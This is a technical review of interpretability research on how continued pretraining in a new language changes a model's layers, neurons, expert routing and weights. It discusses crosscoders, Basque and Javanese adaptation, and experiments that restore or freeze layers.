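For a feature with a norm of 0.9 in the base model and 0.3 in the derivative, R is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A value of 0.5 would mean equal strength in both, so this feature is stronger in the base model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. Other papers put the derivative's norm in the numerator, which gives 0.25, and some divide by the larger norm instead of the sum, which gives 0.17 after rescaling. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

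Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to it. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found that model-specific features tend to fire often and to mix several meanings.

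Some features that appear specific to one model are present in both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two causes in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the sparsity penalty can push its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also learn the same concept twice, once for each model. The researchers found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one per model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

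To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each "chat-only" feature would best help reconstruct the base model's state, and divided this by the amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Most of the chat-only features in Google's Gemma 2 2B failed this kind of check. To address this, the researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero.

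They then added the chat-only features to the base model's state and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the norms didn't predict which features mattered. The repaired method still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to fire on different text. This is a serious limitation for language adaptation, because a derivative might learn Basque partly by applying concepts it already had to Basque words.

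Work from 2026 addresses other failures. Kassem and colleagues argue that crosscoders miss small changes because the few features that can be active at once go to whatever is common in both models. Their Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for differences and adds a term to the training objective:

extra loss = ‖[state(derivative) − state(base)] − Σ fⱼ[dⱼ(derivative) − dⱼ(base)]‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so shared features can't account for the difference. Training also includes each model's answers to the same prompts, which makes the differences easier to find. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with deliberately narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts, and found features that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. Continued pretraining in a new language causes much broader changes, but a shift in moral or political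 tendencies could be small compared with the linguistic changes, so a standard crosscoder might miss it.

A crosscoder can also overstate what two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small models trained separately from scratch. Many features counted as shared because their norms were similar, although their directions in the two models were unrelated. Forcing a set of features to have the same direction in both models helped, but some of the other "shared" features still pointed in opposite directions. Such mismatches are probably less common between a base model and its derivative, because the derivative starts from the base model's weights. Because norms alone can mislead, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also uses angles, and sorts shared features by whether training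 preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected them. It also fits the cut-offs between shared and exclusive features to the data instead of fixing them in advance.

Norms don't show whether a model uses a feature, either. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimate how much removing a feature would reduce a model's preference for a correct word over an incorrect one. They then compare the sizes of these effects in two models:

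relative effect = |effect in model 2| ÷ (|effect in model 1| + |effect in model 2|)

They applied this method to copies of the multilingual model BLOOM saved during pretraining. After 6 billion tokens, some grammatical features worked in only one language, such as a feature for the main verb in English. Later copies had more features that worked across languages, especially languages written in Latin script, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

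This seems to be the closest that published crosscoder work comes to language adaptation. No study appears to have used a crosscoder to compare a base model with its language-adapted derivative. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for small models, since Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two models with a billion parameters takes about six hours on one A100 chip. A new vocabulary is a bigger problem because a crosscoder needs pairs of states for the same piece of text. A derivative that kept its base model's tokenizer would be the easiest place to start.

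### Controls for a sound comparison

All these methods need matched text in both languages, ideally professional translations of the same passages. If the Japanese text is news and the English text is fiction, an apparent difference between the languages may come from the type of text. Running both models on both versions also shows whether a change is specific to the new language. If a middle layer differs between Llama 2 and Swallow as much on English text as on Japanese, training has changed something more general than the processing of Japanese.

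The comparison also needs a second derivative model, trained on the same amount of new text in the base model's main language, with the same learning rate and other settings. Further training changes a model's weights even when the text is in a language it already knows. Suppose a layer's CKA with the base model is 0.90 after training on Japanese and 0.92 after training on the same amount of English. Most of the change would then come from further training in general, and only the remaining difference could be due to Japanese.

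Including English in the adaptation text can change a derivative's abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compared models adapted with and without some English. Including English didn't help the models predict text in the new language, but it raised Llama 2 13B's average accuracy on Basque tasks by over 7 points. Two derivatives adapted on different mixes of text may therefore differ internally for reasons unrelated to the language they were adapted to.

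Finally, researchers should repeat the training with several random seeds, which change the order of the text and any random starting values. *Lost but not erased* calculated its margins of error by resampling models trained from different seeds, so they reflect variation between training runs, which resampling only the test questions would not capture. Crosscoders should also be trained with several seeds, because training one twice on the same pair of models can produce different features. Repeating an adaptation the size of Swallow's would be expensive, so it is more realistic to measure the variation on smaller models and treat small differences between layers in a single large derivative with caution.

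## What happens to language-specific neurons when a model is adapted?

Sarasua and Saralegi found about 17% fewer Basque-specific neurons in Llama-eus-8B, a model adapted to Basque, than in Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was derived from. They suggest that Basque had spread to neurons that don't belong to any one language. This may be right, but the lower count is weak evidence for it. LAPE selects a nearly fixed share of a model's neurons, so it can select fewer for a language even if that language's own neurons haven't changed.

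### The Basque comparison

Sarasua and Saralegi recorded how often each of the 458,752 neurons in each model fired on Wikipedia text in Basque, Spanish, French and English. They used a million tokens per language, a hundredth of what Tang and colleagues used. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores, about 4,590, and assigned each to the languages in which it reached a minimum firing rate, which they don't report.

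Adaptation hardly changed which layers contained language-specific neurons. In both Llama 3.1 and the adapted model, Llama-eus-8B, their number rose from layer 16 to a peak near layer 29, then fell in the last two or three layers. Adaptation did change how many neurons each language had. In Llama 3.1, Basque had the most and English by far the fewest. After adaptation, Basque had fewer and the other three languages had more, but Basque still had the most.

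Sarasua and Saralegi then set each language's neurons to zero in turn and measured perplexity in all four languages. In Llama 3.1, switching off the Basque, Spanish or French neurons harmed their own language most, but switching off the English neurons did not harm English most. In Llama-eus-8B, the results for Spanish and French were the same, but Basque now showed the same pattern as English, and switching off its neurons no longer harmed Basque most.

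Sarasua and Saralegi offer an unverified hypothesis that language-specific neurons turn an abstract concept into the words of one language. On this account, if developers train a model mainly for one language, knowledge of that language spreads over a very large number of neurons and the separate conversion step disappears. This would explain both the low number of English-specific neurons and the fall in the number of Basque-specific ones.

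### How a fixed share distorts the counts

Suppose a model has only four neurons and two languages, and the selection rule keeps the three neurons with the lowest entropy. Each neuron counts for the language on which it fires most. Training changes only neuron D, which used to fire on some Basque text and now fires on less of it:

| Neuron | Basque and Spanish firing rates before | Score before | Basque and Spanish firing rates after | Score after |
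|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57%, 3% | 0.20 | 57%, 3% | 0.20 |
| B | 51%, 9% | 0.42 | 51%, 9% | 0.42 |
| C | 3%, 57% | 0.20 | 3%, 57% | 0.20 |
| D | 15%, 45% | 0.56 | 5%, 45% | 0.33 |

Before training, the rule keeps A, B and C, so Basque has two language-specific neurons and Spanish has one. After training, it keeps A, C and D, so Basque has one and Spanish has two. Basque has lost half of its language-specific neurons, although B fires just as often as before. This could happen in a real model if Basque text at first activated some Spanish neurons and training on Basque made it activate them less.

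The higher counts for Spanish, French and English therefore add little to the evidence, because when the Basque count falls, at least one of the others tends to rise. The changes don't match exactly, since one neuron can count for several languages. The activity threshold can also change. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) follows Tang and colleagues in setting it at a percentile of the model's firing rates, so if most neurons begin to fire more often, the threshold rises, and a neuron whose rate hasn't changed can fall below it.

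A fairer count would apply the base model's entropy cut-off and activity threshold to the derivative, so that the totals could rise or fall. Reporting how many of the base model's Basque neurons still qualify in the derivative would also help, because equal counts can refer to entirely different neurons.

### Has Basque spread to general neurons?

The switching-off test is better evidence for Sarasua and Saralegi's explanation, because it measures what the neurons contribute. But they switched off a different set of neurons in each model. If LAPE no longer selected some neurons that still mattered for Basque, switching off the ones it did select would do less harm. A stronger test would switch off the same neurons in both models, as Le and Li did with a base model and its chat version. If Basque has spread to other neurons, the neurons LAPE found in Llama 3.1 should matter less for Basque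 in Llama-eus-8B.

The comparison may also depend on whether the damage is measured in points or as a percentage. Suppose that switching off the neurons raises Basque perplexity by 20% in both models, from 20 to 24 in the base model and from 5 to 6 in the derivative. Measured in points, the increase is 4 in the base model but only 1 in the derivative, so Basque would seem to depend less on its neurons after adaptation. Sarasua and Saralegi describe their results only as changes in perplexity, so the choice of measure could account for part of the difference.

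A third possibility is that some of the "Basque" neurons in Llama 3.1 were never specific to Basque. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie et al., 2025) applied LAPE to 18 languages. In SeaLLMs3 7B, a model built mainly for Southeast Asian languages, it found that Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili shared neurons. These three languages are unrelated, but the model has probably seen little text in any of them, so some neurons may respond to unfamiliar text in general. Such neurons would look specific to Basque in a comparison with only Spanish, French and English, and they would fire less once training had made Basque familiar. Adding another rare language, such as Quechua, to the comparison would test this.

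Research on pretraining gives some support to the idea of spreading. Chen and colleagues found that models with greater multilingual ability tend to have a larger share of neurons that serve all the languages tested. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to follow an English-Japanese model through training. Early in training, features fired on random tokens in both languages. By the middle, more features fired only for English or only for Japanese. Later, the share that fired for both rose again, this time because they responded to related meanings.

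If continued pretraining follows the same course, the number of language-specific neurons should rise at first and fall later. A single comparison before and after adaptation could then show either a rise or a fall, depending on how long the training lasted. Counting the neurons at several points during the Basque training would show whether the number rises and then falls.

### Other models before and after training

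No other published study seems to have counted language-specific neurons before and after continued pretraining in a new language. Two studies have counted them before and after other kinds of further training, with opposite results.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, trained a ten-language mathematics model to prefer answers that matched its English ones. They called a neuron language-specific if it fired often for one language, language-related if it did so for two to nine, and general if it did so for all ten.

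After the model was trained on Chinese and German, those two languages had on average 37 fewer language-specific neurons and 232 more language-related ones. The languages left out of the training changed almost as much, with 36 fewer and 205 more. Average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.6%, and the left-out languages also improved. Swahili, for example, rose from 50.4% to 59.2%. This fits the idea that a model relies more on shared neurons as it gets better at a language.

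However, the large increases could come from changes in relatively few neurons. If a neuron that served one language comes to serve six, one language loses a language-specific neuron and six each gain a language-related one. Zhang and colleagues also report that 95.6% of the language-specific neurons were the same before and after this kind of training. The training ran for only 1,000 steps on a small set of added weights, so it can't show what training on billions of tokens of new text would do.

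Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to translate between English and one Indian language at a time, with 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for each. They counted neurons with a method based on LAPE, separately for the text the model read and the text it wrote:

| Language | Neurons when reading it, before and after | Neurons when writing it, before and after |
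|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 542, 1,004 | 697, 743 |
| Bengali | 701, 827 | 665, 780 |
| Tamil | 950, 2,562 | 557, 1,370 |
| Telugu | 546, 1,094 | 574, 706 |

All eight counts rose, although the models had become much better at these languages. For example, translation into Hindi rose from 5.9 to 29.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. The higher counts contradict Sarasua and Saralegi's suggestion that the number of language-specific neurons falls as a model improves. But translation is a narrower task than predicting ordinary text, and the increase for reading was mostly next to the embeddings, where a model might simply learn to recognise the new language's tokens.

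Gain and colleagues' counts also illustrate the problem with keeping a fixed share. The team applied the same method to English translations of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu sentences, so there was no difference of language to find. The method still assigned between 3,444 and 3,553 neurons to each language after fine-tuning, more than for any text in the Indian languages themselves. A rule that always keeps the lowest scores will return neurons even when the differences between them are due to something else, such as the topics of the sentences.

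Firing rates can also stay the same when a model's internal states change. Gain and colleagues compared their models trained to translate from English into different languages. In the middle and upper layers, neurons fired at nearly the same relative rates across models, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.98. Yet in the last layer, the models' internal states were dissimilar for the text they generated, with an average CKA score of about 0.25 or lower between one model and the other three. A neuron that fires equally often in two models can still differ in how strongly it fires, which tokens it fires on, and its output weights, and even a perfect count of language-specific neurons would not capture these differences.

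### Expert routing during multilingual training

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can see more directly which parts of the model are used for a language. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers can compare languages by which experts receive their tokens, without first selecting a fixed share of neurons.

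Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, did this with OLMoE, an open model trained mostly on English. It has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and uses 8 experts per token in every layer. They continued its pretraining on 35 billion tokens, drawn evenly from documents in English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. For each language and layer, they measured how widely the router spread the tokens by computing the entropy, H, of its average probabilities for the 64 experts. H is high when a language uses many experts about equally. To compare two languages, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

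JSD = H(average of the two distributions) − average of the two H values

This is 0 if both languages use the experts in the same proportions, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they share no experts.

Before the multilingual training, the router sent the other languages to a fairly small set of experts that they largely shared, especially in the middle and later layers. English used a wider and rather different set. After the training, the other languages spread over more experts and became more like English in this respect, although Khandelwal and colleagues had expected the training to separate the languages. The divergence between languages stayed about the same in the middle layers, fell slightly in the first and rose mainly in the last.

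Part of this spreading may come from the training method, which penalizes the model for overusing some experts. While other languages were rare in the training text, the model could send them to a few experts with little penalty. Once they made up most of the text, the penalty would have pushed the model to spread them out. But the penalty applied in every layer, so it doesn't explain why the languages separated mainly in the last layers.

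Shared vocabulary seems to explain more. In the last layer, languages with more tokens in common had more similar routing (the rank correlation between shared vocabulary and routing divergence was −0.56). Language family, grammar, sound and geography were weaker predictors. Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of their tokens, had similar routing, while English and Dutch, which belong to the same family but share only about 9%, did not. Some of the apparent specialisation by language may therefore be specialisation by token, which would be natural in layers close to the next-token prediction.

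These results support the outer-layer hypothesis for the late layers but not for the early ones, where routing became less language-specific. They also don't show that the middle layers stayed the same, because the router used more of the middle experts for the new languages than before, and the weights inside each expert could have changed even where the routing did not.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested whether the specialised experts were useful for learning a related language. They adapted the multilingual model to Catalan, Estonian, Marathi, Slovak, Ukrainian and Urdu, with about 300 million tokens each. For Estonian, for example, they trained the experts most associated with Finnish. The table gives the average accuracy over the six languages on MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one:

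| Part of the model trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.9% |
| Random experts in the last two layers | 73.8% |
| Language-specific experts in the last two layers | 78.7% |
| Language-specific and shared experts in the last two layers | 83.6% |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6% |
| Whole model | 89.7% |

Training the language-specific experts alone added only 1.8 points. Also training five experts per layer that were active for every language brought the gain to 6.7 points. Training a larger set of language-associated experts reached just 77.7%, so the number of trainable weights doesn't fully explain the difference. Even in the layers where languages were most separate, learning a new language depended heavily on experts shared by all languages. Training the whole model added 5.1 points over training all the experts in the last two layers, so a substantial part of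 the improvement required changes elsewhere, in attention, the embeddings or the earlier layers.

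## Which layers change when the whole model is trained on a new language?

Training Swallow and Llama-eus-8B updated every layer, so the middle layers could change too. Studies of this kind of training seem to disagree about whether they do. One reports that the middle layers keep their function, and another that they changed enough to make a model clearly worse at reading comprehension. Both can be right if training alters the middle layers even when the new language doesn't require it. Most of the evidence suggests that it does, although the amount of change seems to depend heavily on the base model and the training recipe.

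### Evidence that the middle layers keep their function

Earlier research located multilingual abilities in attention as well as in the early and late layers, and mathematical reasoning mainly in the middle layers, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025).

*Disentangling Continued Pre-Training* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this view in continued pretraining. It covers derivatives of base models across several language families, scripts, model sizes and architectures, and concludes that a derivative keeps its ability to solve tasks in a semantic hub, while "interface layers" adjust to the new distribution of tokens. Exchanging half of the parameters between a base model and its derivative reduced performance by only 0.3%.

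A loss this small means that the exchanged parts were interchangeable for the tasks tested, even if their weights differed.

Tran and colleagues also report that attention matters more than the feed-forward parts. The attention weights changed more, and replacing them substantially reduced performance. If this is right, counts of language-specific neurons leave out the part of the model that adapts most, because they cover only the feed-forward parts. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite this result and two earlier fine-tuning studies with similar findings. They suggest that attention is essential for low-level, language-specific processing because it gives the model access to earlier tokens.

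Measurements of the weights are less consistent. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on multilingual examples and another on safety examples. The multilingual copy's weights changed most in the early and late layers, and the safety copy's in the middle layers. This fits the outer-layer hypothesis, but such fine-tuning is much shorter than continued pretraining.

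*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* used continued pretraining on 200,000 Tibetan texts to adapt Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer model. After the embedding and output matrices, the largest changes were in the feed-forward gate weights, which determine whether a neuron fires, in layers 21 to 23, about 60% of the way through the model. This seems to contradict Tran and colleagues on attention, but the Tibetan study didn't correct for matrix size. A gate matrix in Qwen2.5-3B has over five times as many entries as the largest attention matrix, so if every weight changed by the same amount, the norm of the gate matrix's change would be 2.3 times as large. But size can't explain why layers 21 to 23 stood out, because the gate matrices are the same size in every layer.

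### Damage in the middle layers of Gemma

Ahuja and Blevins provide the clearest evidence that continued pretraining can change the middle layers in a way that affects performance. They trained gemma-3-4b on 32 languages from five families (Slavic, Germanic, Indic, Austronesian and Romance) without freezing any layers. Average perplexity in those languages improved from 10.19 to 7.20, but accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, fell from 69.9% to 60.2%.

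Interpolating the 19 middle layers from their base weights to their trained weights lowered accuracy at every step, by 7.69 points in total. Changes in these layers therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the accuracy loss.

The damage also affected languages the model knew well. Accuracy in English fell from 81.3% to 67.4%, a larger drop than in any other language except Romanian, even though English was one of the 32 training languages and the model had become slightly better at predicting English text. Training evidently harmed something that many languages depend on, which would be expected if the middle layers represent them all in a similar way.

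Ahuja and Blevins then restored six layers at a time. This table gives the change in points compared with the trained model, with translation averaged over the five families:

| Layers restored | Reading comprehension | Translation into English | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | +2.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 | −6.4 | −0.5 |
| 24 to 29 | −0.3 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
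| 27 to 32 | +0.4 | −23.5 | −13.5 |
| 28 to 33 | +0.7 | −7.5 | −8.5 |

Nearly all of the translation loss from restoring layers 10 to 15 was in translation into English. The trained weights in these layers contributed little to writing the other languages, as the outer-layer hypothesis predicts. With these layers restored, the model also kept 88% of its improvement in perplexity.

Even the loss in translation into English may not mean that the changes to layers 10 to 15 were useful. When Ahuja and Blevins restored all 19 middle layers, including these six, translation into English improved slightly in every family. Restoring more layers should remove at least as much useful training, so the loss from restoring only six probably comes partly from a mismatch with the trained layers around them. The comparison isn't exact, because the six-layer test covered only two languages per family.

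The large losses from restoring the late layers are also hard to interpret. Restoring layers 27 to 32 harmed translation into English, which the model could already write, more than translation from English. If training these layers had mainly taught the model to write the new languages, restoring them should have harmed translation from English more.

One reason may be that the scores partly measure whether the model gives a usable answer. When translating into English, the base model scored 35.5 from Samoan but only 19.1 from Indonesian and 22.2 from Russian, which can't plausibly reflect how well it knew those languages. For 22 languages that were not in the new text, training raised the score for translation into English from 31.8 to 51.3, even though the model became worse at predicting text in those languages. The model may have learned to answer in the expected form, and restoring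 late layers may have undone this.

Training altered Gemma's middle layers, and much of the measurable effect was harmful. But the experiment doesn't show that learning 32 languages required those changes.

### Protecting layers during training

Ahuja and Blevins also tested whether they could prevent the damage by protecting layers while the model learned. They did this with five separate models, one per language family, instead of the 32-language model. One method froze six layers. The other, called L2-SP, let the layers change but added a penalty for moving away from the base weights:

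loss = usual loss + 0.05 × Σ (weight − base weight)²

The sum covers only the six protected layers. Ahuja and Blevins protected layers 10 to 15 for the comprehension test and layers 5 to 10 for the translation test, because restoring those layers had given the best results in the 32-language model. The perplexities in this table are for the versions with layers 10 to 15 protected or restored:

| Model | Reading comprehension | Translation (ChrF) | Perplexity |
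|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.9% | 33.3 | 10.19 |
| 32-language model | 60.2% | 53.7 | 7.20 |
| 32-language model, six layers restored | 66.1% | 54.7 | 7.55 |
| Family models | 69.6% | 44.1 | 7.30 |
| Family models, six layers restored | 71.2% | 45.2 | 7.62 |
| Family models, six layers frozen | 71.1% | 43.1 | 7.56 |
| Family models with L2-SP | 71.3% | 42.7 | 7.58 |
| Average of the family models' weights | 71.1% | 47.3 | 9.06 |

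Freezing layers 10 to 15 raised comprehension slightly above the base model's level while keeping most of the improvement in perplexity. But freezing explains little of the gap between these models and the 32-language model, because the family models lost almost no comprehension without it, and it added only 1.5 points. The 32-language model was trained on more languages, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high, and for up to 50,000 steps instead of about 17,000. Any of these differences could explain why it lost more comprehension.

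Averaging the weights of the five family models preserved comprehension equally well and didn't require choosing layers, but the averaged model had learned much less of the new languages. Freezing six other layers and repeating the reading test would help show whether layers 10 to 15 are special or whether any limit on change has a similar effect.

Freezing layers 5 to 10 during training didn't improve translation overall. It helped the Germanic and Indic models but harmed the other three, while restoring the same layers after training helped four of the five. Ahuja and Blevins suggest that the frozen layers may have needed to change for translation, or that the other layers adapt differently when these six are frozen. On 22 related languages left out of training, the models with frozen layers still scored below the base model on comprehension in every family.

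Restoring the base model's layers 27 to 32 had opposite effects on translation in two derivatives, so results from one derivative may not generalise to others. It lowered the 32-language model's translation score by 18.5 points but raised the Austronesian model's from 25.0 to 40.3. The Austronesian model had returned nothing for 57.5% of translation requests, or 38.9% in a second run, and the restoration reduced this to 7.0%. However, the Austronesian model's perplexity rose from 6.75 to 7.95, so it lost some of what it had learned about the languages.

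### Translation models that changed most in the middle

A model's internal states can also change most in the middle layers when its performance improves. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, Stap (2025) fine-tuned Tower, a family of models built on Llama 2, to translate between up to twelve languages. Stap used SVCCA to compare the fine-tuned models' states with Tower's. Average similarity was lowest at layer 12 (0.91). *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (2025) reports the same experiments and the same figure.

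This is weak evidence about national models. The training used about 2,000 examples for each of up to 132 translation directions, which is very little compared with Swallow's 100 billion tokens, and it covered only one task. Tower was also derived from Llama 2, so the comparison leaves out anything that changed when Llama 2 was turned into Tower.

A score of 0.91 is still fairly high, and changes in early layers could have lowered it even if layer 12's weights had barely changed.

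But the finding is evidence against treating every change in the middle layers as damage. The model trained on all 132 directions differed most from Tower and translated best, even between the six languages on which Stap had trained a more specialised model. Stap attributes the improvement to greater sharing between languages in the middle layers. In a map of the states at layer 12, the average distance between translations into Czech, Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian fell from 0.55 to 0.47, a small shift compared with the standard deviation of about 0.28. Restoring Tower's middle layers and testing translation again would show whether the changes there caused the improvement.

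### What changes inside a weight matrix

The size of a weight change doesn't show what kind of change it was. Singular value decomposition gives more detail by writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the incoming state points in the direction v, multiplies the result by a strength s, called a singular value, and writes it to the output in the direction u. Training can change the strengths, the directions or both.

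*Diffract*, an ICML 2026 paper, examined continued pretraining on mathematics, code, instructions and natural text. The strengths (singular values) stayed nearly the same, and most of the change was in the directions. Suppose training rotates both output directions of a two-part matrix by 10 degrees within their plane. The strengths and the overall norm stay exactly the same, so comparing only the singular values before and after training would miss a relative weight change of 2 × sin 5°, or about 0.17.

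*Diffract* also found large differences between attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention. Undoing up to 60% of the changes to heads caused no measurable loss, and restoring the least important heads improved benchmark accuracy by up to 4%. The paper didn't study adaptation to a new language, but if the same holds there, much of the weight change in a derivative is unnecessary, and the useful part may be concentrated in a few heads. Averages over whole layers would hide this. It would also fit Tran and colleagues' finding that replacing attention does substantial harm, since replacing every head would replace the few that matter.

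### Why the results differ

The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. If Tran and colleagues exchanged mostly middle layers, as their conclusion about the semantic hub suggests, their experiment resembles Ahuja and Blevins's restoration of 19 out of 34 layers, because in both the base model's middle layers worked well with a derivative's outer layers. In Gemma, they worked better than the derivative's own middle layers because training had made those worse.

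The effect of restoring layers also depends on the language. Restoring Gemma's first nine layers improved translation into English by 0.9 to 4.4 points for Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages, but worsened it by 3.3 points for Indic languages and 1.7 for Austronesian ones. The changes in the early layers therefore seem to have been useful mainly for languages further from English. Script can't fully explain this, because the Austronesian languages in the study use the Latin alphabet while several of the Slavic ones use Cyrillic. The amount the model had to learn can't fully explain it either, because perplexity fell more for Germanic languages than for Indic ones.

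Builders also differ in how much text they include in the base model's main language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pre-training for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 7B once on Basque alone and once on a mixture with 20% English. The two versions became similarly good at predicting Basque, with perplexities of 3.58 and 3.35. But the Basque-only version's weights had moved seven times as far from the original as the mixed version's by step 100, and fifteen times as far by step 1,000.

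The model trained only on Basque also lost much of its ability to work out a task from examples. Elhady and colleagues tested this with Copain, a set of puzzles without instructions. For example, the model sees several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and has to give the largest number in a new list. Accuracy was 44.7% before training, 43.4% after training on Basque and English, and 20.1% after training on Basque alone. The Basque-only model's accuracy dropped almost to zero in the first few training steps and only partly recovered.

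The reported distances may be exaggerated. According to the paper, the Basque-only version moved further in its first ten steps than the other version did in all 10,000. But the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 steps, so the first ten updates should have been very small.

Better evidence that limiting the movement protects the ability comes from two other methods, which worked about as well. One included English only in the first tenth of training. The other used no English, but after each step it set the weights to a mixture of 92% of their previous values and 8% of the new ones. However, limiting movement too much also limits gains in the new language. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, preserved most of the Copain score but barely improved results on Basque tests.

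The need for English also depends on the base model and the language. Llama 3.1 8B already handled Basque fairly well, and training it without English hardly affected its Copain score. The model's average on the Basque tests was 54.8% without English and 55.8% with it. But for Llama 2 7B in Arabic and Indonesian, Copain accuracy fell to 32.6% and 30.8% even with English in the mixture. The same recipe could leave one model's shared abilities intact and damage another's. Elhady and colleagues averaged the weight changes over all the layers, so their results don't show whether the middle layers changed most.

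This research suggests another explanation for the damage to Gemma. Ahuja and Blevins gave the model two worked examples before each reading question, so part of what looked like lost comprehension may have been a lost ability to follow examples. A shortage of English can't be the whole cause. English made up only about 3% of the 32-language model's training text, but four of the five family models had none in theirs and still kept nearly all of their accuracy in their own languages. Their lower learning rate and shorter training may have protected them. Testing the 32-language model on Copain before and after restoring layers 10 to 15 would show whether changes there had harmed its ability to learn from examples.

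These layer patterns may not hold for newer base models. Many recent open models, including those in the Qwen and Nemotron families, replace most of their standard attention layers with recurrent layers, which need less computation and carry a compressed summary of earlier text. Bandarkar and colleagues found that in models with only standard attention, similarity between languages rises smoothly towards the middle layers and falls near the end. In the hybrid models, similarity changed abruptly around the remaining full-attention layers, most sharply at the first one. The Welsh model Jupiter-N has a Nemotron base, so results from Llama 2 or Gemma may not be a reliable indication of which of its layers changed.

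## Can a model learn a language while its middle layers stay frozen?

If a developer freezes a base model's middle layers, trains the rest on Javanese, and gets a model that handles Javanese well, then the middle layers didn't need to change for the model to learn the language. Middle layers could still change a lot in a model like Swallow, whose developers trained every weight. In Gemma-3-4b, for example, ordinary training changed the 19 middle layers enough to harm reading comprehension, although Ahuja and Blevins could freeze six of them with little loss in performance.

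Experiments suggest that a model can learn much of a language while most of its middle layers stay frozen. However, the experiments are small and mainly test translation and comprehension.

### Training a model from its two ends

Salim, Ku and Pao ran the most systematic test in *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (2026). They adapted the 32-layer Llama 2 7B to Javanese and, separately, to Sundanese, using 52,000 instruction-answer pairs translated into each language with Google Translate. They trained only the layers nearest the input, only those nearest the output, or equal numbers at both ends, and increased the number of trained layers step by step up to all 32.

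The models translated single words between the new language and French, German, Russian or Chinese, which tested comprehension and production separately. Training only the last 10 layers was enough for high accuracy when translating into the new language, while training only the first 10 brought no gain. Translating out of the new language depended on the early layers. Accuracy soon came close to that of the fully trained model when layers were added to training from the input end, but hardly improved from the output end until the early layers were included. Models with only their late layers trained also did poorly at classifying sentiment and answering school questions, which depend more on understanding the language than on writing it.

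Training the first and last layers together worked best. A model with only its outermost eight layers trained, a quarter of the total, performed within 2–3% of one with every layer trained. Salim and colleagues call this method CogSym. When they moved the eight trained layers inward in steps, word translation got steadily worse, and a model with only the central eight (layers 12 to 19) trained did about as badly as one with no training. The other tests showed the same trend to varying degrees.

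This is good evidence that adapting the outer layers can be enough and that adapting a few central ones isn't. However, the division between comprehension and production may be less sharp than the results suggest, because the two series of experiments also trained different vocabulary matrices. Training from the input end included the embeddings but left the output matrix frozen, while training from the output end included the output matrix but left the embeddings frozen. A model with a frozen output matrix might struggle to produce Javanese words however well its late layers adapted. Repeating both series with both matrices trained would show how much of the effect comes from the layers.

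The training was also much lighter than a national model's, using translated instructions instead of billions of tokens of ordinary text, and the two languages are related. The school questions came only from primary-school tests, because Salim and colleagues expected higher grades to require cultural knowledge that their training data wouldn't supply. Their results therefore concern vocabulary and grammar more than knowledge of the society that speaks the language, and that knowledge may depend on other layers.

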